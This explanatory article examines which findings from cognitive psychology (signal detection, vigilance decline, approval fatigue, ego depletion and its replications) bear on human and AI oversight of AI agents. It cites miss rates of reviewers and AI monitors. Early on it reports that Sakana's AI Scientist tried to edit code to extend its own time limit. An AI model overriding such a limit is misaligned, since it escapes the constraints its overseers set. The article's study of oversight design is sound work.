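# Which findings from human cognitive psychology can safely inform the oversight of AI agents

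## Who oversees AI agents, and how psychologists measure their errors

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of how people attend, remember, judge and decide. Since the 1940s, its researchers have also studied people who monitor machines, from radar operators to airline pilots. Designers of oversight for AI agents draw on that work, sometimes by citing an experiment but more often by borrowing its vocabulary. They say that reviewers suffer "fatigue", that a long run of approvals "depletes" them, or that they "over-trust" the system. Some of these ideas rest on large experiments that other laboratories have repeated, but others, such as ego depletion (the claim that using self-control on one task worsens self-control on the next), have replicated less reliably. A finding that holds for people also may not apply to a machine that does the same job.

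### Agents and their overseers

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan through other software. It may run code, edit files, browse websites or send messages. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, divides an agent into a language model, which interprets the goal and makes the plan, and an action layer, which executes the plan with tools, memory and outside services. Because the agent chooses the procedure, its user delegates decisions as well as labour. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the room this leaves for failure. They give the example of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead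 of shortening the experiments, as it should have.

Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, divide oversight into three practices. Steering happens before the run, when the user sets the agent's permissions and budget, supplies context, and decides which actions will need human approval. Real-time monitoring happens during the run, when someone follows the agent's steps and can stop it. Post-hoc auditing happens after the run, when someone reconstructs what the agent did from its output and logs. Approval prompts, which pause an action until a person allows it, are partly steering and partly monitoring, because the user chooses in advance which actions will trigger a prompt and answers the prompts during the run.

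Auditing can be difficult even when nobody is in a hurry. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which made a log of 7,230 words. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its figures fell within the permitted error, so an auditor who checked only the output would have passed it. Only a review of the procedure revealed that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group.

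Different psychological findings apply to each of these practices. Answering prompts involves many quick decisions, nearly all about harmless actions. Monitoring involves watching for a long time for something that may never happen. Auditing is more like proofreading. An experiment in which people watch a display for two hours applies fairly directly to monitoring, but much less to an audit done the next morning.

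People other than the one at the screen also oversee AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs from two other kinds. In systemic oversight, developers look for trends over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

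The overseer, meaning whoever checks the agent's actions, can be a person or another AI system, called an AI monitor. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a language-model classifier judges risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and the AI monitor took over most approvals for them.

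### One sentence, three claims

A psychological claim about oversight may therefore concern the human reviewer, the AI monitor or the agent under observation. The claim that "performance falls over a long session", for example, needs separate evidence for each.

Evidence about human reviewers has to come from people who make many decisions, with real problems to catch among them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous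 command, so these rates come from different people, and those who answered more than 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The test still provides evidence about people doing roughly what a reviewer of an AI agent does.

It provides no evidence about the AI monitor, which must be tested separately by placing the same dangerous action after a short history and after a long one. When Anthropic ran its classifier on the commands that the testers had seen, the classifier blocked 89% of them, and the rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. This result covers only one monitor and one kind of session.

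For an agent, the relevant measure is the quality of its own work at each step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on synthetic tasks with a known right answer at every step, such as keeping several account balances up to date. In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Most of the models were small or already old, so these accuracy levels are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The decline can be explained without fatigue, because Mittal found that an agent rarely recovered after one mistake, and a wrong balance in a ledger makes later balances wrong too. A human reviewer who misses one bad command won't necessarily miss the next for the same reason, so the human and agent curves may have nothing in common except their similar decline.

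### How psychologists decide that an effect is real

Suppose a researcher suspects that tired reviewers miss more dangerous commands. Tiredness is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements, such as questionnaire answers or slower replies. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct. Slow replies would be a doubtful measure of tiredness because careful reviewers also reply slowly.

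The researcher then needs an effect size, a number for how large the difference is. A common one is d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their average). If rested reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors on average, tired reviewers catch 77, and the standard deviation in each group is 9, then d is 3 divided by 9, or 0.33. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen tired reviewer will do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.1 corresponds to 53%, and a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, to 71%. An effect of 0.33 can therefore matter to an organisation that reviews thousands of actions a day, even though it is nearly useless for predicting how one reviewer will do on one afternoon.

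Whether to believe the number depends on how researchers produced it. In a preregistered study, they record their hypothesis and analysis before they collect data. A team that planned to count missed commands then cannot quietly switch to reaction times if it finds no difference in misses. Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. If twenty teams test an effect that does not exist, on average one will get a statistically significant result by luck, and that may be the only result published.

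A meta-analysis combines the results of existing studies into one estimate, for example by averaging forty experiments on tired reviewers and giving the larger ones more weight. Any publication bias in those studies carries over into the estimate, so if the forty published experiments exaggerate the effect of tiredness, their average will too. In a many-lab study, many laboratories run the same experiment to a common plan and pool the results. For example, twenty laboratories might give the same reviewing task to 2,000 volunteers. This avoids much of the publication bias because every laboratory's data are counted, whatever they show. When a meta-analysis of older work and a large preregistered many-lab study disagree about whether an effect exists, the many-lab study usually deserves more weight, provided its task produces the state it is meant to test.

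### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Those terms concern differences between groups. To describe the mistakes of a single overseer, psychologists use signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to think about people who check AI outputs. Imagine a reviewer who sees 100 agent actions, of which 20 are dangerous. (Real sessions contain far fewer; the number keeps the arithmetic readable.)

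| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous actions | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| 80 safe actions | 8 false alarms | 72 correct rejections |

The label "correct rejection" is awkward here, since the reviewer approves the action. What the reviewer rejects is the idea that something is wrong.

This reviewer is right 88 times out of 100, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 80 times. Overall accuracy mixes sensitivity with the criterion, which the theory treats separately. Sensitivity is how well the observer distinguishes targets from non-targets, here dangerous actions from safe ones. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two imaginary people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test. They have the same sensitivity, but the lower scorer is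 more willing to say yes.

Both quantities come from two rates, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks (H) and the share of safe actions that the reviewer blocks (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written d′, is how much more suspicious dangerous actions look to the observer than safe ones. Like the effect size d, it is measured in standard deviations, but it compares kinds of action as one observer sees them rather than groups of people. A c of zero means that the observer favors neither blocking nor allowing, and a higher c means that the observer requires more evidence before blocking. For the reviewer in the table, H is 0.80 and F is 0.10, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2.

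Now let the same reviewer, two hours later, catch only 10 of 20 dangerous actions. Two quite different changes could lie behind the drop.

| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 16 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 10 | 26 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Both later cases have the same hits and differ only in false alarms, which rise with lower sensitivity and fall with a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that much research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection over the course of a watch, has had trouble separating these two causes. People raise so few false alarms in the usual tasks that the number has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks just like lost sensitivity.

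The distinction decides what a designer should do. A reviewer who can no longer tell dangerous commands from safe ones needs better information about what a command will do, or less to read, or a rest. Telling that reviewer to be more suspicious would mostly produce more blocked safe work. A reviewer who can still tell them apart but waves doubtful cases through has a different problem, and the remedy lies in the instructions, in the price of refusing, or in feedback on planted test cases. (How strict the criterion ought to be depends on how rare the danger is and what each kind of error costs.)

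The same arithmetic works for AI monitors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation, and whether each customer review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed accounts. The models caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations throughout, but false alarms on correct ones rose from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues read this as a looser criterion, not the loss of sensitivity that accuracy alone would suggest. They recommend a more capable model when sensitivity is low and recalibration when the criterion is misplaced. Their estimate of d′ is less firm than it looks, because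 z is undefined at a hit rate of 100% and the estimate then depends heavily on the standard correction for perfect scores.

Sometimes d′ and c both change at once. Anthropic's classifier first applies a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter has flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of safe ones, while the full pipeline missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. From these rates, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. The full pipeline separates dangerous from safe actions better, but it also needs stronger evidence before it blocks, so it looks worse if judged only by its misses. The miss rates are based on only 52 real cases, so the decimals are unreliable.

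The number usually missing for human reviewers of agents is the false alarm rate, or how often they block safe commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from the developer site scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. It found that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. These rates do not carry over to work, because about a third of the commands were threats and people were playing for fun. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used a more realistic task, but the company published no figure for how often testers refused safe commands. The fall from 17% to 5% could therefore mean that testers stopped recognising danger, or that they still recognised it but stopped refusing.

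## Stating what a proposal borrows

Tester fatigue is an easy explanation for the fall in refusals in Anthropic's test. Fatigue is a construct borrowed from psychology, and a designer can check the explanation against the research only if it is stated precisely enough to be wrong. It must specify who is affected, what exposure produces the effect, which outcome changes, by how much, and through what cause. The sentence "reviewers suffer from fatigue" is rewritten below with the figures from Anthropic's test.

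| Part | In the vague sentence | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Reviewers" | Paid professional testers in a coding study |
| Exposure | Missing | 50 or more permission prompts in one session |
| Outcome | "Suffer" | Refusing a clearly dangerous command |
| Amount | Missing | About 5%, against about 17% early in a session |
| Cause | "Fatigue" | Unknown, as Anthropic reports no measure of tiredness |

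Each part needs its own evidence. A study of people who feel tired after eight hours differs in both exposure and outcome from a study of people who miss commands after 50 prompts. The cause matters most when choosing a remedy. A break should help a tired reviewer, but it may do nothing for one who has learned that prompts are almost always harmless.

Writing out the parts also shows where a word changes meaning between fields. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. Self-control here means being in charge of one's own actions, which a drunk or exhausted person is not. In research on ego depletion, it means the effort of overriding an impulse. Someone who treated ego-depletion findings as evidence about the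 paper's requirement would change the claim without noticing.

### "Approval fatigue"

Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This definition covers the people, the exposure and, loosely, the outcome. The name suggests that tiredness is the cause, but when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it described the same behaviour as a habit. In its usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. General tiredness should make people careless about plans too, so the difference fits habit better. This evidence is weak, though, since people often reject a plan because they want something else done, and nearly all permission prompts concern harmless commands.

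Other writers use the same term, or similar ones, but give different causes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and the explanation given is that users habituate to the prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes reflexive approval to "decision fatigue", a concept closely related to ego depletion, and counts it among several "well-studied mechanisms". The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time.

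*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows how a cause borrowed from psychology can obscure a simpler one. Of the 290 reports it examines of agents mishandling files, user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes in a "YOLO mode" that runs everything without asking. The paper attributes this to "decision fatigue in psychology", but also says that users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. Users who switch off prompts for that reason have chosen to accept the risk, and may not have been tired when they did so. In another 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a well-rested reviewer could not see from the prompt.

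The exposure also varies. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the most experienced tenth of their reviews than in the least experienced tenth. Over the same period and in the same repositories, approval of code written by humans fell, and the typical size of the agents' submissions barely changed. Reviewers wrote 22% less in comments on particular lines, while submissions waited 3.5 times as long for a review. The paper attributes this to habituation under a growing workload. Tiredness within a session cannot easily explain a change that builds up over many separate reviews. But a higher approval rate does not show that reviewers missed more faults. Size is a crude measure of difficulty, and reviewers who learned to give their agents better instructions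 would also have had good reason to approve more.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to define the amount. It splits the effect of a tool on people who have been using it (τ) into the effect it would have on people meeting it for the first time at that same point (δ) and a remainder due to habituation (Δ):

τ = δ + Δ

Suppose a warning raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points among newcomers and by 4 among people who have seen such warnings for a month. The habituation effect is −6 points. The drop could occur because people heed the warning less often, or because they now heed it in cases where it helps less. In the paper's simulation of alert fatigue, only the first happens. The comparison with newcomers is useful because both groups can be at the same hour of the same working day, so ordinary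 tiredness affects them equally.

### A legal duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. The Act calls this automation bias and names no other cognitive bias.

Two of the five parts are fairly clear. The people are those whom an organisation assigns to oversight, and the exposure is the output of a high-risk system, particularly information or recommendations for a decision that a person will make. An agent that acts by itself and occasionally asks permission fits this description less well. The outcome is less clear, because relying on an output is over-reliance only when the output is wrong. The article does not state an amount or a cause.

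A law that covers many kinds of system can reasonably leave those details blank. The difficulty is that Article 14's remedy for automation bias rests on the assumption that awareness is useful, and whether aware overseers catch more errors is a separate empirical question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has settled when an overseer counts as recognising automation bias. An overseer could get full marks on an auditor's questionnaire and still approve a wrong output. Article 14 is far more concrete about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which an auditor can check from records, though there are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

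### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the fullest case for designing oversight around human psychology. It starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. The paper argues that AI agents make this problem worse. The user has to pursue a task, approve actions, judge their safety and keep track of a plan while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The paper sums up its position as "oversight degrades the overseer": using the agent erodes the abilities that this work requires.

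The argument draws on many constructs that operate over different timescales. Automation bias, anchoring (agreeing more readily with a suggestion seen before forming one's own view) and a preference for quick, intuitive thinking over slow deliberation concern a single decision. Approval fatigue, complacency, mental overload, falling vigilance and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing and why) build up as the work goes on. Skill loss and dependence on AI develop over longer periods. The slogan therefore covers at least two kinds of exposure, hours of approving and months of delegating, and evidence about the effects of one does not establish the effects of the other.

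Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, from interface design to work schedules. Four of them show how far the supporting research must be extrapolated to apply to the oversight of AI agents.

| Remedy | Idea behind it | Setting of the research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Long sessions wear down mental sharpness | Vigilance tasks with rests and interruptions |
| Rotation between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | Prolonged monitoring tires people and makes them passive | Monitoring of automated systems; control of several unmanned vehicles |
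| Friction, such as recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | People accept suggestions without analysing them | Decisions made with AI advice |
| Planted errors | Missed errors reveal failing judgement | X-ray screening of baggage |

None of the four proposals gives quantities. The proposal for breaks does not include how long reviewers can work before they decline, or how many more errors they would catch when rested, so a designer could not use it to decide when breaks should happen. Planting errors depends least on the borrowed psychology, because a designer can count how many a reviewer catches without knowing why the reviewer misses the rest. But Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, and choosing among those requires knowing the cause. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance,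 and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Because this part of the argument concerns the agent, testing it would require evidence about how agents change in training, which experiments on human attention cannot supply.

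Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that the cognitive effects are overstated. According to this objection, the effects are real but modest, and will shrink as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Designing around today's findings would then mean designing for a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a changing plan, which is much harder. They add that reports of failing attention are increasing and are consistent with brain recordings of people who use language models. Finally, they argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt or researchers can study them, and that better reasoning can make some failures more common, such as inventing tools that do not exist.

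The objection is about the size of the effect, and none of these replies includes an estimate of it. The first is persuasive that the task is difficult, but people do adapt to difficult tasks. The evidence in the second consists of a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post, a doctor's newsletter about software that writes clinical notes, and brain recordings of people who were writing essays with a chatbot, not overseeing an agent. The third gives a sensible argument, based on risk, for not waiting for people to adapt, but it leaves the size of the effect open. The studies of Anthropic's testers and the 400 code reviewers are better evidence against the objection because both measured a change in what people approved as their exposure grew.

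### A curve for tiredness

Some proposals do state an amount, in the form of an equation. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a system called FALCON that decides, case by case, whether an AI classifier or a human expert should label an image. Earlier systems of this kind, known as "learning to defer", mostly treated the expert's accuracy as fixed. FALCON lets it change with n, the number of cases the expert has handled so far:

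warm-up, until case n₁: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²

decline, from case n₁ on: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Accuracy climbs to a peak at case n₁, then slides along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. The decline is half complete at case n₂, and a larger k makes it steeper. Cases that the AI handles add nothing to n, and the expert recovers only between sessions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the curve with three settings, which look like this in a session of 100 cases:

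| | Start | Peak | Floor | Peak at case (n₁) | Halfway down at case (n₂) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5 | 37.5 | 0.10 |
| Example 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.09 |
| Example 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 |

The expert in the first example labels everything correctly at the peak, but is right 85% of the time midway between cases 37 and 38 and about 73% of the time by case 60.

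These are very large effects, and little in the paper supports them. Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as psychologically grounded. For the S-shaped decline they cite a 2015 article by Steven Estes, "The workload curve: Subjective mental workload", whose title refers to how loaded people feel rather than how often they are right. For the warm-up they cite Newell and Rosenbloom's work on practice, in which each repetition brings a smaller gain than the last, whereas the squared term in FALCON makes the gains grow until the peak. The floors used in training also differ by dataset, from 0.3–0.4 for judging the emotion in a photograph to 0.6–0.7 for classifying slides of colon tissue, and the paper reports no measurements of tired people on either task.

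The only human data in the evaluation come from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, with no warm-up. Zhang and colleagues compare these readers with their simulated experts on the colon slides. The readers' final rate lies within the simulated floors of 60–70%, but the simulated experts fell from peaks of 90–100%, so they lost between 20 and 40 points while the readers lost 12. The recall rate is also a hit rate, and without data on false alarms it cannot show whether the readers lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion.

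FALCON outperformed the older methods in these simulations, including the simulation that used the film readers' decline. This is good evidence that the method copes with experts who tire in this way, but no evidence that real experts do, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simulated people. When they simulated experts who stayed accurate throughout, sharing the work between human and AI no longer beat the better of the two working alone.

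### When more review is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, brings the tiring expert into the oversight of coding agents, and credits FALCON with the idea. A guard scores each action that an agent proposes, lets low-risk actions run and escalates the rest to a person. Turan's formula for the chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

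The load is the number of actions the reviewer has reviewed, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to a load of 25. At a load of 50, the excess is 25 and r is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. At a load of 65, the excess is 40 and r reaches its minimum of 0.2, where it stays for higher loads.

Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions, labelled by hand, and varied how many the guard escalated.

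| Capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More review therefore makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. A smaller example has 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and evenly spread, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer's average r is 0.56, and they catch between five and six of the ten dangerous actions. A more selective guard escalates only 50 actions and misses one of the dangerous ones, but average r rises to 0.87 and the reviewer catches nearly eight of the remaining nine. If the reviewer instead always caught 80%, however long the queue, they would catch 7.2 dangerous actions with the selective guard and 8 with full escalation, so more review would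 be safer.

Turan calls the result "a direct consequence of the assumed monotonically-fatiguing reviewer" and proposes studying real reviewers to find the true fatigue curve. Turan also points out that a fresh reviewer who never errs is unrealistic. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so a long run of prompts cannot explain most of their misses.

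The description of the paper's reviewers needs the same care. Turan reports that reviewers agree only moderately on which actions are risky, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers were three personas played by a language model: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Turan describes the personas as a proxy for people, and a designer who quotes the score should include that description.

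### Tracking the reviewer instead

A designer can borrow less from psychology by tracking the particular expert's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change over a session, then adjusts as it finds out whether the expert's recent answers were right. The system needs no theory of why the expert is getting worse, and it can also track an expert who improves.

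To find real experts to imitate, Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs, and compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 with the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for only 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had failed the attention checks. The three workers they chose to simulate differed. One was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then collapsed, another dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered fully, and the third improved, held steady, declined and partly recovered. The task was short and easy, so the study cannot rule out larger declines in a day of hard reviewing, but it suggests that a steep fall for everyone is a poor default assumption.

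For their test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues based the expert on the working week of hospital radiologists. At a realistic scale, the expert's performance varied too little to change which cases the system should hand over. The researchers therefore enlarged the variation within each day, sixfold for one group of radiologists and threefold for the other, and doubled the differences between days. They call the result a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate of how radiologists perform.

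A third test, on hate speech, reuses FALCON's curve of warm-up and decline, with a peak of 0.99 and a floor of 0.60. Mou and colleagues chose those values and say they did not fit any of them to data. The same curve appears in two papers, but the second use adds no evidence that people tire in that way.

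## Checking the replication record: ego depletion

The papers that blame careless approvals on "decision fatigue" draw on research on ego depletion. After writing out such a claim in full, a designer can look up what happened when other laboratories tested it. Researchers have published more than 1,000 studies of ego depletion and several meta-analyses, and they ran four many-lab studies between 2016 and 2025. Prominent psychologists still disagree about what the results mean.

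### Radishes, chocolates and the strength model

In *Ego depletion* (1998), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues reported four experiments. In the first, people who made themselves eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. In the second, which is the closest to a reviewer's work, making a meaningful personal choice also made people give up sooner. In the third, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at solving anagrams, and in the fourth, a task that required a lot of self-control made people more passive afterwards.

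In most later studies, researchers randomly assign people to a hard or an easy version of one task, then give everyone the same second task. The depletion effect is how much worse the group given the hard version does on the second task.

Baumeister's strength model compares self-control to a muscle that tires with use. In this model, all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply, so resisting chocolate leaves less for working on a puzzle. Without the assumption of a shared supply, an experiment in which people ate radishes and resisted chocolate would have no bearing on people who approve an AI agent's commands.

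In a later version of the theory, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) suggest that the brain starts conserving energy well before it runs out, and that people can still use the rest when a task matters enough. This fits experiments in which a good incentive restored performance, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since participants who show no depletion may have cared about the second task. In 2012, Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed a rival account that doesn't assume a limited supply of energy. In their account, effort is unpleasant, so people become less willing to exert themselves after doing so for a while.

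### What the published studies added up to

In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests from 83 studies in a meta-analysis. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) reports that the average effect was d = 0.62. If that were the true effect, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time.

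Carter and McCullough then looked for signs that null results were missing. They estimated the studies' average power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, at 0.55. At that power, about 83 of the 151 results should have been positive, but 104 were. They concluded that the published studies almost certainly came from a larger body of work with more null results.

This kind of selection exaggerates effects more when samples are small. With 30 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.52. If journals print only significant results, published studies of that size will report a medium effect or larger even when the true effect is close to zero. When Carter and McCullough corrected for the influence of small studies, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. A second meta-analysis, with stricter entry rules and some unpublished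 studies, found much the same. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, the one exception was studies that used standardised test scores as the outcome.

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that if luck had produced the hundreds of positive findings, just as many studies would have found that depleted people did better, and almost none have. That would follow if researchers published every significant result, whichever direction it went. But a team that expects worse performance and finds better performance may well decide that something went wrong and not publish the study.

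The statistical corrections are not decisive either, because their results depend on which studies are included. Junhua Dang, a psychologist who later led two of the many-lab studies, excluded studies whose first task he judged ineffective and found a medium effect, even with one of the corrections that Carter had used. Reanalysing the old experiments could not settle the question, so researchers needed new data.

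### The first many-lab study

Hagger, whose meta-analysis had supported ego depletion, worked with Nikos Chatzisarantis to organise the first large test. For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks. Participants pressed a button when they saw the letter "e" in words on a screen, but the depletion group had to not press it if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the odd one out, which is harder when its position conflicts with its value, as in 112, where the 2 is in third place.

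The pooled ego depletion effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Only three laboratories found an effect distinguishable from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Hagger and Chatzisarantis add that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect.

Critics replied that the first task had not depleted anyone. In the version Baumeister used in 1998, participants crossed out every "e" until it became a habit, and then had to override it. The 2016 version left out the habit-forming stage. In a commentary on the study, Dang (2016) pooled the data from 2,058 participants and found that the depletion and control groups barely differed in how tired they felt (d = 0.07). Within the depletion group, people who reported more effort did worse on the digit task, while the control group showed no significant relationship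 between the two.

The tiredness ratings are a serious problem for the study as a test of the theory. The result for effort is weaker evidence, because participants were not randomly assigned to find the task effortful. Those who struggled with the vowel rule may be worse at such tasks in general, and the control group's version may have been too easy to identify similar people there. Dang also tested the ratings of difficulty, tiredness and frustration, and none showed the pattern.

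Hagger and Chatzisarantis defend the task on the grounds that participants had to suppress an urge to respond quickly to any "e", and that it lasted about as long as the tasks in many earlier experiments that had found depletion, including the one they were repeating. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018) point out in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* that the original experiment had no habit stage either, so the lack of one in the replication cannot easily explain the failure to replicate.

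Vadillo and colleagues also tested ego depletion using data that other researchers had collected for another purpose. In Many Labs 3, thousands of people did a series of short tasks in random order. One was a Stroop task, in which people respond to the colour of a word, such as "blue" printed in red, and ignore its meaning. Another measured how long they would work on anagrams, some of them unsolvable, with a limit of 240 seconds. Among 2,062 people, those who had already done the Stroop task gave up about half a second sooner, a difference well within what chance could produce.

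However, time spent on the anagrams hardly fell over the half-hour session (its correlation with position in the session was −0.05). Vadillo and colleagues conclude that persistence at anagrams may be a poor measure of any kind of tiredness. That possibility weakens their null result, but also casts doubt on the earlier studies that reported depletion with the same measure.

### Two attempts with better tasks

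In a preregistered experiment in 2017, Dang and three colleagues found an effect of 0.48 using a Stroop task followed by an antisaccade task. In the antisaccade task, a sign flashes on one side of the screen and a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other, so people who glance at the flash tend to miss the letter. Dang, Barker and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people for *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, published in its final form in 2021. The depletion group named the colours of 256 words, three quarters of which appeared in a colour that conflicted with their meaning. In the control group, every word matched its colour.

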